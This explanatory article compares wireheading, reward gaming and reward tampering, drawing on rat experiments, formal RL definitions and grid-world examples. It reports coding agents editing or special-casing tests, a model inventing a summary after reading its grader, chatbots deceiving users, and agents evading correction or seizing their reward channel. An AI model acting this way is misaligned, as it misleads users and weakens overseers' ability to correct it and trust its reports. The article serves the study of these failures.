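# Would an AI System That Wireheads Be Safe to Deploy? How Wireheading Differs from Ordinary Reward Hacking

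## Reward, motivation and where the word "wireheading" comes from

An AI system wireheads when it tampers with the mechanism that measures its performance, so that it registers success however the task turns out. For example, a cleaning robot might earn points when its camera shows a clean floor. A robot that sweeps the dirt under the rug to collect its points is exploiting a flaw in the scoring, while one that gets into the program that counts the points and fixes the count at its maximum is wireheading. Researchers call both *reward hacking*, the umbrella term for scoring well without doing what the designers wanted.

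Neither robot is worth buying, but people disagree about what the second one would do. Some expect it to do nothing, since it already has all the points it can get. Others expect it to resist anyone who comes to reset the counter. Both predictions depend on claims about what reward is and how it affects the system that receives it.

### How reward shapes a system

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts in a situation, and a scoring rule turns what happened into a number. A training program then adjusts the system so that actions that scored well become more likely in similar situations and actions that scored badly become less likely. This process repeats, often millions of times.

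The *policy* is the part of the system that acts. Formally, it maps each situation to a probability for each available action. The *reward function* is the rule or program that turns what happens into a number, and the *reward signal* is that number as it reaches the system or its training process. In a system that works properly, the signal is whatever the function outputs, but the signal can be altered without changing the function. Similarly, a pupil who breaks into the school office can change a recorded mark without changing the marking scheme.

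Designers choose a reward function to stand in for what they want, but the two often differ. If a chess program earns points only for winning, its reward function matches the designer's goal but gives it little guidance during the game. If the designer also awards points for captured pieces, the program may learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

Training usually comes in separate stretches, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. Each stretch is an *episode*, the set of actions that share one reward in training. Where rewards arrive at several points along the way, what the actions share is a total, and designers often weight that total so that early rewards count for more than late ones. This is discounting. The discounted return from time *t* is

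G<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t+1</sub> + γR<sub>t+2</sub> + γ²R<sub>t+3</sub> + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the very next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as the next one.

Whether an agent wireheads can depend on the discount factor γ. Suppose a parcel-sorting robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends sorting, and can sort forever. It could instead drive to a control panel, which takes three steps with no reward, and set its own reward to 2 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.9, sorting forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and going to the panel gives 0.9³ × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 14.58. With γ = 0.5, sorting gives 2 and going to the panel gives 0.5. An idealised agent that always picks the actions with the highest expected return would therefore go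 to the panel when γ = 0.9 and keep sorting when γ = 0.5.

Real learners may fall well short of that ideal. The simplest kind has no model of its surroundings, so it cannot predict that using the panel would lead to high reward. It would have to use the panel by chance during training and collect the reward, and the training program would then strengthen whatever it had just done. Other systems build a model of the world and plan with it, so they could in principle foresee the benefit of a panel they had never touched.

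### Training and deployment

Most people now use "AI" to mean large language models, programs that produce text one fragment at a time. A model first learns to predict the next fragment across an enormous quantity of writing. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model answers a request, and something scores the answer. Sometimes the scorer is a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For programming tasks, it is often automatic tests that the code passes or fails. The training program then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

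An episode here may be a single answer or several hours of work in which the model runs hundreds of commands on a computer and gets one score at the end. With a single score at the end, developers commonly skip discounting, which amounts to setting γ to 1. The model does not normally see the score. The training program uses it to change the model's weights, so the reward affects the model only by slightly changing how it behaves afterwards.

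A model usually stops receiving reward once the developer releases it. Its weights stay fixed, and no reward function runs when it answers a customer. If the customer clicks a thumbs-up button, the click may influence how the company trains a later version, but it doesn't reach the model that wrote the answer. One exception is a model that the developer keeps training while people use it.

A deployed language model receives no reward, so it doesn't fit much of the older thinking about wireheading, which assumes an agent that receives reward for as long as it runs. But the model keeps the habits and aims it learned in training. If it scored well in training by rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass, it may go on rewriting tests for a customer, even though it gains nothing by doing so. We therefore need to ask whether a model's training gave it an aim involving reward, and what that aim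 would lead it to do where no reward arrives.

### The rats

The picture of an agent with a lever connected to its own reward comes from experiments on animals. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain and gave the rat about half a second of current whenever it walked into one corner of its enclosure. In his later account, *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds recalled that the rat left the corner, circled and came back. It came back sooner after the second pulse and stayed after the third. By giving a pulse for each step in the right direction, he could then steer it to any corner that an independent observer picked. Luck played a part. An x-ray suggested that the tip of the electrode lay in or near the septal area, a region towards the front of the brain, but nobody ever verified the spot definitively, according to a more recent article, *The Convergence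 Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*. When Olds tried to repeat the result with Peter Milner, who was teaching him the technique, some animals seemed to like the current and others to dislike it.

To measure the effect, the experimenters wired a lever in a small box so that the rat could deliver the current to itself, and they counted the presses. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, and a large literature followed.

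Four years later, Olds (1958) described how strong the effect could be in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. A rat whose lever did nothing pressed it by accident about 25 times in the first hour, and about five times an hour or less after that. A rat whose lever delivered a rewarding current pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. At the most effective sites in the brain, the rate reached 7,000 presses an hour. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

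The popular image of an insatiable animal fits only the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a small structure deep in the brain. They kept pressing the lever for as long as they physically could. Rats with electrodes further forward slowed down when they had the lever all day. One of them pressed it a thousand times an hour when it had the lever for one hour a day, but only a thousand times over the whole day when it had the lever for all twenty-four.

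Some of Olds's colleagues suspected that the current only agitated the rats, which then pressed the big lever by accident as they moved around the small box. He answered with tests in which the rats had to work for the stimulation. They learned mazes with brain stimulation as the only reward, and ran them without mistakes a full day after their last dose of current. They also crossed a floor that gave painful shocks to their feet, and put up with stronger shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would accept for food. Olds's *Pleasure Centers in the Brain* also describes rats that pressed one pedal as many as 100 times to gain access to a second pedal that worked the electrode.

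In the best-known version of the story, the rats die. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the risks of AI, reports that some of them pressed until hunger or thirst killed them. In Olds's own account, the rats did not starve. They had 45 minutes a day in a box with a food pedal, just long enough to eat what they needed. When he added a pedal for brain stimulation, they gave up food almost entirely, and he wrote that they would have starved "but for the benign intervention of the experimenter".

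Rats can't report how the current felt, and later work has cast doubt on another part of the popular story, that it felt wonderful. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, separates "liking", the pleasure of having a thing, from "wanting", the pull towards it. The two usually occur together, but wanting depends on a different and much larger brain system that uses the chemical dopamine. After reviewing electrode studies of the 1960s, most of them on the hypothalamus, Berridge concluded that the current certainly triggered wanting but may not have caused much liking.

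Part of the evidence comes from giving rats stimulation they had not worked for. They suddenly began to eat, drink or mate, rather than settling down in contentment, and human psychiatric patients with similar implants reported sudden urges of the same kind. The correction has limits, though. It rests on later electrodes, mostly in a different part of the brain from the first rat's. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure*, a post on the forum LessWrong that makes the same argument from transcripts of human patients, concedes that a few of them did seem to feel pleasure. Olds himself thought the patients' reports were confused but on the whole positive. The rats would clearly work very hard for the current, but it is a guess that they were in bliss.

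The difference between pleasure and wanting matters for how machines behave. A blissful rat would seem to have what it was after and no reason to do anything more, but a rat driven by wanting would keep seeking the reward. The rats that ran mazes and crossed electrified floors look more like they were driven by wanting. They are only a loose model for an AI system, because the experimenters supplied both the electrode and the lever, and a rat has no idea that someone could unplug it. The experiments measured what a rat would go through to reach the current, and did not test whether it would try to stop a person from taking the current away.

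### From science fiction to AI

The word "wireheading" comes from fiction. Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy*, first published in 1969 as *The Organleggers*, centres on the death of a "wirehead", a person with an implant that sends current directly to the brain's pleasure centre. In Niven's stories this is the most addictive habit known, and most wireheads die because they stop looking after themselves. Niven explains the device by referring to the rat experiments, in the version where the rats press the lever until they die.

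By the mid-2010s, researchers were using "wireheading" for AI systems that interfere with the source of their own reward. AISafety.info explains the idea with a counter inside the agent's head that records how satisfied it is. The agent wireheads if something turns the counter up while its goals in the world remain unmet. The site notes that the word is also used for an AI that is told to make people happy and drugs them or stimulates their brains. That is a separate problem, because the AI is acting on people rather than on its own reward, and it is pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

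According to AISafety.info, wireheading could be benign if the AI simply stopped doing anything, but a serious problem if a powerful AI took steps to make sure that nobody could stop it. A third possibility is a system that threatens no one but is useless, because it has stopped doing the work people relied on it to do. Which outcome to expect depends on how the system tampers with its motivation and whether anything outside itself still matters to it afterwards. Niven's addict, slumped in a chair with the current on, suggests that nothing does, but Olds's rats crossed an electrified floor to get back to the lever, which suggests that a wireheaded system might still act to keep its reward.

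## Gaming the score, tampering with the score and changing one's own goal

### One robot, four tricks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office cleaning robot to explain several ways AI systems can go wrong. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it might cover them with something it can't see through, disable its own vision, or hide from people so they can't tell it about new messes. All of these keep the score high and leave the office dirty, but they interfere with different parts of the process that produces the score.

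Such tricks are easier to tell apart if we specify the robot's parts. Suppose a camera photographs the floor every minute, and a scoring program awards 10 points, minus one for each piece of dirt in the photograph. The robot also has a planner, which predicts the result of each action the robot could take, rates each prediction and picks the action with the best rating. The designers want a clean office. Six pieces of dirt are on the floor, so the score is 4.

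The robot can sweep the dirt under the rug. The camera then takes an accurate photograph, the program correctly counts no dirt in it, and the score goes to 10. The flaw is in the rule, which awards points for a floor that looks clean. This is *reward gaming*, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward function while leaving the function and its inputs intact.

The robot can cover its camera. A black photograph shows no dirt, so the score again goes to 10. The program still works as written, but the photograph no longer contains any information about the floor. This is *reward tampering*, which means interfering with the process that computes the reward. Researchers call this form input tampering because the robot has interfered with what goes into the scoring program.

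The robot can rewrite its scoring code so that the program outputs 10 whatever the photograph shows. This is also reward tampering, but here the robot tampers with the reward function itself. It can get the same result more directly by leaving the code alone and writing a 10 into the memory that holds the score.

Finally, the robot can *alter its own goal* by rewriting the function it uses to plan so that every prediction gets the top rating. The camera and the scoring program still work, and the score stays at 4, but the planner now rates a dirty office or a burning one as highly as a clean one.

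Wireheading is reward tampering aimed at the agent's own source of motivation, so whether covering the camera counts as wireheading depends on how the robot's planner rates its predictions. If the planner rates them by the score it expects to receive, covering the camera is wireheading because it raises that score. If the planner rates them by how much dirt the office will contain, and the score only goes into a report for the manager, covering the camera isn't wireheading, because it would fool the manager without improving the planner's rating.

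### How the published definitions differ

Amodei and colleagues defined reward hacking broadly, as finding an easy solution that formally maximises the objective but perverts the designer's intent, and called it "a generalization of the wireheading problem". They used the word "wireheading" for one of its several causes, which is that an agent could tamper with the physical sensor or transistors that compute its reward. Even an abstract reward, such as the score in a board game, depends on such hardware. They discussed the robot that closes its eyes under a different cause, the difficulty of rewarding a goal that the agent can only partly observe.

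Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) split reward hacking into gaming and tampering. An agent games the reward when it exploits a mistake in the reward function, and tampers when it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The paper lists four possible targets of tampering: the human feedback that trains a learned scorer, the observations the scorer uses, the scorer's code, and the machine register that holds the result.

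"Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling" (2018) illustrates gaming with an experiment on Atari games. Researchers trained a scorer, froze it, and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the frozen scorer rose while its real game score plummeted. For tampering, the paper uses Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. The paper describes such examples as somewhat contrived. That was fair in 2018, but many agents now work by editing files on a computer, and those files sometimes include the ones that determine their score.

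Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, made the idea of tampering more exact with a small grid world. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and at each step it receives

R<sub>t</sub> = θ<sub>diamond</sub> × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ<sub>rock</sub> × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds, so θ<sub>diamond</sub> should be 1 and θ<sub>rock</sub> should be −1. At the start, the reward function favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also step on two tiles, each of which flips one of the numbers between −1 and 1.

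The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and then brings in the diamond earns 1 per step. If it avoids the user and pushes in the two rocks, it earns 2. If it sets both numbers to 1 and pushes in everything, it earns 3, although the user's intended function would give that result 1 − 2 = −1. Everitt and colleagues also count avoiding the user as tampering, because it prevents a correction. They also include *feedback tampering*, in which the agent influences the human feedback that trains the reward function.

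Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function's inputs separately. In another version of the grid world, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like little pictures taped to a camera lens. The camera still records whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer corresponds to the real diamonds as intended. Everitt and colleagues therefore define input tampering as pushing the relationship between the image and the real diamonds outside its intended range. This definition is awkward because they first exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming".

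Leo Gao uses four terms in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*. Specification gaming means getting a high value from the reward function in a way its creators didn't intend. Tampering with the function's inputs is like putting on a virtual reality headset, and tampering with the function itself is like changing oneself through meditation. Gao uses "wireheading" only for tampering directly with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, as a drug that mimics dopamine does. By this definition, the robot wireheads when it writes a 10 into memory but not when it rewrites the scoring code.

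Gao describes gaming as "caring about the real world in the wrong way" and the other three as not caring about the real world. A commenter replied that these three belong together because in each the agent makes the same error of treating interference with the process that produces the reward as a real improvement.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes wireheading by the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel meant to measure progress towards its intended goal, instead of moving towards that goal. His example is an AI whose task is to raise air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its internal reward counter, threatens the people who decide its reward, or sets every barometer in the world to read high. Pumping carbon dioxide into the atmosphere until the pressure rises would be terrible, but Armstrong doesn't call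 it wireheading, because it changes the atmosphere itself and not just the measurement.

Applied to the cleaning robot, the definitions give these results:

| What the robot does | Leike and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | Gao | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeps dirt under the rug | Reward gaming | Borderline | Specification gaming | Borderline |
| Covers its camera | Reward tampering | Input tampering | Input tampering | Wireheading |
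| Rewrites its scoring code | Reward tampering | Reward function tampering | Reward function tampering | Wireheading |
| Writes a 10 into memory | Reward tampering | Reward function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |

None of the four has a separate name for rewriting the planner.

Authors also disagree about whether wireheading is a kind of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues clearly treat it as one. Gao uses "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming, which makes wireheading separate. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) first contrasts the two, describing reward hacking as the exploitation of a function that works as designed but measures the wrong thing. It then calls wireheading a subset of reward hacking, specific to tampering with the observation channel.

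Other terms vary just as much. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase as the umbrella term and places reward tampering under it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, applies "wireheading" to an agent that takes control of its reward signal, its sensors or both. Some authors use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training, while others also use it when a finished model exploits a test.

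This disagreement is mostly about words. Hiding dirt and rewriting the scoring code both produce a high score and a dirty office, so it makes sense for one term to cover both. Separate terms within it are still useful because, as Leike and colleagues point out, a more accurate scoring rule would help against gaming but not against tampering, which bypasses the rule.

### The boat race and the robot hand

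A well-known case of reward hacking, first described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), involves an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that pursuing a high score would lead the agent to finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

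This is reward gaming, because the targets gave points exactly as the game's makers intended and nothing interfered with the counter. The reward function and the course were both at fault. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, suggest that the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out differently or there had been no lagoon. They divide reward hacking into cases where the reward is flawed and cases where the environment has too few constraints, and they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy".

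Armstrong thinks the boat probably didn't wirehead, because steering around and hitting targets is what the agent was supposed to do. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent went in circles for points in a much richer game like SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect building and running a whole city. So under his definition, whether similar behaviour counts as wireheading depends on how much the score was supposed to measure.

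A simulated robot hand is harder to classify. Researchers trained it to grasp objects by showing people pairs of video clips and asking which looked closer to success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Both Dharna and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues treat this as exploiting a flawed source of reward, understandably, since the camera worked and the people judged the clips as before. But the hand also broke the relationship between the image and the grasp, which is how Everitt and colleagues define input tampering. A cleaning robot that held a photograph of a spotless floor up to its own camera would do much the same thing.

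### The coding agent that edits its tests

Many coding benchmarks score an agent by running tests on the folder of code that it leaves behind. *Truthgate* (2026) notes that this is a weakness because a cheating agent controls that folder. On ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that nobody can pass honestly, frontier models often use this control to pass anyway. Some of their methods game the score, and others tamper with it.

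Some models special-case the tests by writing code that recognises a test's input and returns the expected answer without working it out. This is gaming, because the tests remain intact. Others modify the tests. If those tests produce the score, the model has rewritten its reward function, which is tampering. Still others redefine the comparison operator, which decides whether two values are equal, so that a wrong answer can count as equal to the right one. It seems more accurate to call this tampering too, since the tests no longer check anything even though their text hasn't changed.

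An agent can also game its score by reading the scoring code without changing it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models a set of tasks in which one task description was an empty file. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count any high-scoring action that developers or users didn't intend as gaming, so their definition would also include editing the script.

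Identical edits can also affect different things. If the grader runs its own private copy of the tests, a model that edits the copy in its folder has not changed anything that determines its reward. When a released model edits a customer's tests, there is usually no reward to tamper with, so the edit is weak evidence about whether the model would interfere with its own motivation.

### The chatbot that manipulates its users

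When people's ratings provide the reward, the scorer is a person, and it is less clear what would count as tampering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to encourage users who wanted approval for drug use or theft, and to report that failed bookings had gone through.

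Everitt and colleagues had called this kind of behaviour feedback tampering. They suggested that if social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more likes, as some people suspect, present-day systems already tamper with their reward. Williams and colleagues chose the term *feedback gaming* because their chatbots mostly exploited users' existing weaknesses. They thought "tampering" suited deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing what a user values. They conceded that one could also describe the behaviour mathematically as modifying the user's reward function.

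Their reasoning works well for the user who wants approval for taking drugs. This person would have rated encouragement highly before the conversation began, and the chatbot provides it. The reasoning fits the false booking less well. The user still wants a ticket, so their standard hasn't changed, but the chatbot has given them false information about whether they have one. This resembles covering the camera, except that the chatbot deceives a person instead of a scoring program.

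Another experiment comes even closer to tampering. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the chatbot for advice. In the simulation, those who went ahead had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, and the chatbot learned to push users to go ahead. It raised its ratings by changing what users did and how they felt afterwards. "Gaming" is a reasonable label for all these experiments, but it covers behaviour ranging from flattering people to changing what they do in their lives.

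### The chess test and the problem of intent

All these definitions depend on what the designers wanted, and sometimes that isn't clear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an earlier test of OpenAI's model Astra. According to the instructions, the model was being evaluated on "your ability" to play chess, and only a win would score. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, was available on the same computer. The model used Stockfish in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned Stockfish in its final output.

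Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count the available tools as part of its ability. So the next version of the instructions linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short file defining it as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The model read the file, didn't use the engine in any of the five games, and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 variations to find the smallest change that would work. The model used the engine in one game out of ten when "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", and in three out of ten when the linked definition said only "Your own knowledge".

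Hoang argues from this that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. The distinction is sound, but the experiment doesn't show which of the two happened. A clearer instruction would help a model that had misunderstood the first version, but it would also restrain one that had understood it and exploited the loose wording. The model didn't mention the engine, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, although the published instructions didn't ask it to report its methods. A commenter objected, more practically, that someone using an AI for real work can't try every phrasing and keep the one that gave the intended result.

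The model did not tamper with the score here, because its wins on the board were real and the scoring worked. The dispute is over whether it gamed the test or just followed its instructions literally. Whether a change is tampering also depends on what the owner intended, since a robot does nothing wrong if it updates its scoring code because its owner asked it to. But instructions are far less often unclear about whether a system may change its own score.

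### Is tampering just an extreme form of gaming?

In the rug example, most people would call it gaming when the robot lays the rug over the dirt on the floor. But the robot could instead hang the rug from a stand in the middle of the room, then gradually move the stand toward the camera until the rug touches the lens. By the end, the robot has covered its camera, which is tampering. The rug blocks the camera's view of the dirt at every stage, and there is no obvious point at which gaming becomes tampering.

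Armstrong makes a similar argument with his barometers. An AI that builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air is clearly wireheading, while one that does the same with a single dome around the whole planet is not. The small domes could grow and merge until they became the large one, so there must be ambiguous cases in between. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes. An AI trying to raise the readings would build small ones, and an AI trying to raise the planet's air pressure would build one big one. If so, the goals may be distinct even though the actions form a continuum.

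Africa and Ting's formal definition doesn't remove the vagueness, because someone must first decide what belongs to the world and what belongs to the measuring equipment. They call an action task-focused if it affects what the scorer observes only by changing the state of the world. In symbols, O(o | s′, a) = O(o | s′), which means that once we know the resulting state s′, knowing the action a gives no further information about the observation o. An agent wireheads when it picks an action that fails this test in order to exploit the observation. Sweeping dirt under the rug passes, because the dirt has moved and the camera records the result. But covering the camera also passes if the description of the state includes whether the camera is covered.

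Everitt and colleagues accept the same point about their own definition. In their grid world, the special tiles belong to the reward function only because the designers interpret them that way. Without that interpretation, an agent that steps on them is just making good use of its environment.

The difference between gaming and tampering is one of degree, and where the line falls depends partly on what the designers decide. The distinction is still useful because they have to make that decision anyway. Anyone who sets up a coding agent has to choose which files it may edit, and the files it may not edit are a good first guess at what counts as the scorer.

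### Seizing the reward channel or altering the goal

To predict what a robot will do after it tampers with its score, we need to know whether it still has its original goal.

A cleaning robot might have a planner that rates each predicted future by the score the robot would receive in it. If the robot rewrites the scoring code, it has *seized the reward channel*. The planner works as before and still rates futures with a high score above those with a low one, but the score no longer depends on the dirt. It now depends on the new code, the memory chip and the power supply, and on nobody restoring the old program.

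Gao's description of tampering as not caring about the real world needs a qualification. A tampering agent no longer cares about the part of the world its designers had in mind, but the equipment that delivers its reward is also part of the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure.

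Suppose the robot that rewrote its planner changed U, the function that rates outcomes, so that every outcome is worth 10. An idealised planner picks the action with the highest expected value of U, but every action now has an expected value of 10. Cleaning the floor, standing still and letting someone switch it off are equally good under the new function, so the robot has no reason to protect anything, including that function.

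This result depends on the new function being flat. If the robot instead changed its goal to give the top rating to every future in which it was still running, it would have a strong reason to stop anyone from switching it off. To predict what a system will do after it changes its goal, we need to know the new goal.

Gao warns that changing an agent's reward function isn't the same as changing what the agent wants. For a language model in training, the reward function is part of the training program, while any aims the model has are in its weights. If the model rewrote the reward function to give every answer full marks, its weights wouldn't change at that moment. Many training methods compare each score with the average of other scores, so if all the scores were equal, there would be nothing to reinforce. The model would tend to keep whatever aims it already had.

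In some designs, though, the reward function and the goal are the same thing. Everitt and colleagues describe agents, based on a proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that plan by applying their current reward function to predicted futures. If such an agent rewrote its reward function, it would change its goal, but it would judge that plan by its current function, which gives a low rating to a future full of dirt. Amodei and colleagues compare this foresight to that of a person who would probably enjoy an addictive drug but doesn't want to become an addict.

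An agent that has to learn its goal from evidence is an intermediate case. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) distinguish two ways such an agent could deceive itself: it could make a goal appear satisfied, or it could distort the evidence about which goal it is supposed to have, so that it settles on an easier one. For example, a cleaning robot that isn't sure whether its owners want a clean office or a quiet one might arrange to hear only requests for quiet. Its planner is unchanged, but it now pursues a different goal from the one it would have learned by hearing every request.

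For an idealised agent, a weak preference differs in kind from no preference. Suppose the robot multiplies every rating in its planner by a thousandth. The best action is still the best, so the robot behaves exactly as it did before. An agent that cares only a little about its score, and about nothing else, will protect it as carefully as one that cares a great deal. Its behaviour changes completely only when the ratings become exactly equal. A real robot might stop acting well before that point if each action carried a fixed penalty that didn't shrink with the ratings, and a trained network may contain no single rating function that it could flatten.

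## Which kinds of agent would tamper with their own motivation

An agent that plans will tamper with its own motivation on purpose only if tampering looks good by the standard it uses to choose its actions. Theorists compare two idealised agents. A *reward maximiser* picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward signal. A *utility maximiser* picks the actions it expects to lead to the best world, as rated by a function it already holds. Given the same abilities and opportunity, a reward maximiser will usually tamper and a utility maximiser usually won't.

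### Two robots that look for blue

Suppose an engineer builds two robots to find blue things. One is designed to maximise its reward, and it receives one point for every blue pixel in its camera image. If it can predict that a blue screen in front of the lens would turn every pixel blue, it will put one there and leave it in place. After that, the main threat to its reward is someone taking the screen away.

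The utility-maximising robot keeps a model of its surroundings and counts the blue objects in the model. It can predict that the screen would fill its camera image with blue. But the predicted world contains no more blue objects than before, so the robot gains nothing by moving the screen. It would be fooled only if its model left out everything it couldn't currently see.

This robot could also edit its own code so that red objects counted as blue. But it judges the edit by its current function, and a future in which it spends its time on red objects contains fewer blue ones, so it rates the edit as a loss. The reward maximiser, by contrast, treats the rule that turns a scene into points as just another part of the world, and will change the rule if that gets it more points.

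Researchers often discuss this problem using a *delusion box*, an imaginary device that gives an agent control over everything it observes. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that an idealised reinforcement learner would choose to use one. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) calls this a precise analogy to the rat with its lever, because in both cases an action directly raises the reward. He adds that the analogy can't be as precise for an agent without a reward signal.

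Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, imagine an automated system administrator that earns reward for keeping a computer system fast and secure. While inspecting a suspicious process, it notices that a variable in memory matches its own reward almost perfectly. It finds that changing the variable can push its reward far above the normal range, and then starts encrypting the system so that nothing can lower the reward again. Its designers had written the reward function carefully and trained the program thoroughly, but neither precaution removed its incentive to tamper.

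### Rating the future by today's function or tomorrow's

The difference between the two agents comes down to which version of the reward function they use to rate a predicted future. Write R(S; θ) for the reward that a function with settings θ gives to a state of the world S. An agent choosing an action at time *k* could add up its future rewards in either of two ways, which Everitt and colleagues set side by side:

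Reward maximiser: R(S<sub>k+1</sub>; θ<sub>k+1</sub>) + R(S<sub>k+2</sub>; θ<sub>k+2</sub>) + …

Present-function agent: R(S<sub>k+1</sub>; θ<sub>k</sub>) + R(S<sub>k+2</sub>; θ<sub>k</sub>) + …

The reward maximiser rates each future state by the function that will be in place then. The present-function agent rates all future states by the function it has now, which makes it a kind of utility maximiser. Its actions can change later settings of the function, but those settings don't appear in the sum it maximises. Its actions can't change the current setting, θ<sub>k</sub>, which was already in place when it chose them.

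Suppose the cleaning robot now faces ten pieces of dirt instead of six, which lowers its score to 0. The robot can clean the room, or rewrite the scoring program to report 100 and leave the dirt. A reward maximiser expects 10 from cleaning and 100 from rewriting, so it rewrites. A present-function agent also expects the program to report 100 after the rewrite, but it rates the dirty room by the present rule, which gives 0, so it cleans.

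Everitt and Hutter distinguish an agent that predicts the evaluations it will receive from one that predicts possible futures and evaluates them itself. They prove that for the first kind, a reward maximiser, any future in which the reward signal is always at its maximum is optimal, regardless of how the signal got there. Such an agent has no incentive to tamper only in the trivial case where its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

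A present-function agent is harder to build than to describe, because the program has to predict a future and then rate it in a separate step. Many learning programs instead learn a single estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring, which mixes the prediction with the rating. Everitt and Hutter knew of no way to separate the two in such programs and left it as an open problem.

### Protecting a goal

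A present-function agent has no reason to rewrite its reward function, but it may have a reason to stop others from rewriting it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents would want to preserve their reward functions so that their future actions would keep serving their present goals. If the cleaning robot expects someone to reprogram it to water plants, it can predict that the room will get dirty again. A dirty room scores badly under its present function, so preventing the reprogramming may be worth some effort.

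Omohundro assumes the agent expects that changing its goal would change its later behaviour. Everitt and Hutter contrast this with an agent that plans as if it would follow its chosen policy forever. Such an agent sees no danger in a plan that would get it reprogrammed, because it doesn't predict that it would act differently afterwards. Everitt and Hutter cite formal proofs, by Everitt, Filan and colleagues in 2016 and by Hibbard in 2012, that only an agent that foresees such changes in its behaviour gains an incentive to protect its goal.

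A reward maximiser with this foresight would instead protect its interest in the reward signal. It would have no particular attachment to the reward function, because it would still seek a high signal if someone changed that function. But if it could edit itself to be indifferent to reward, it would predict that the edited agent would stop collecting reward, and it would reject the edit unless the reward was certain to keep coming anyway. A reward maximiser that plans well would therefore seize its reward channel but would generally not alter its own goal.

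### Rocks and diamonds

The grid world that Everitt and colleagues used to define tampering also shows what these agents do when their function is wrong from the start. The agent begins with +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, the reverse of what the user wants, and it can either let the user correct these numbers or flip them itself. Its main plans earn the following at each step once it has moved everything into place:

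| Plan | Rated by the function then in force | Rated by the starting function | Rated by what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then bring in the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user and bring in both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond number to +1 and bring in everything | 3 | 1 | −1 |

A reward maximiser picks the plan worth 3. A present-function agent that foresees the effect of a correction picks the plan worth 2 under its starting reward function. This agent never touches the tiles, but it walks around the user to avoid a correction and then fills the goal area with rocks, so by the user's standard it does even worse than the agent that tampers.

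A present-function agent that ignores the effect of a correction when it plans does what the user wants. It sets out to collect rocks and plans as if it would keep collecting them even if its function changed, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It passes the user, receives the correction and collects the diamond instead. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had used the same trick to design agents that people could safely interrupt.

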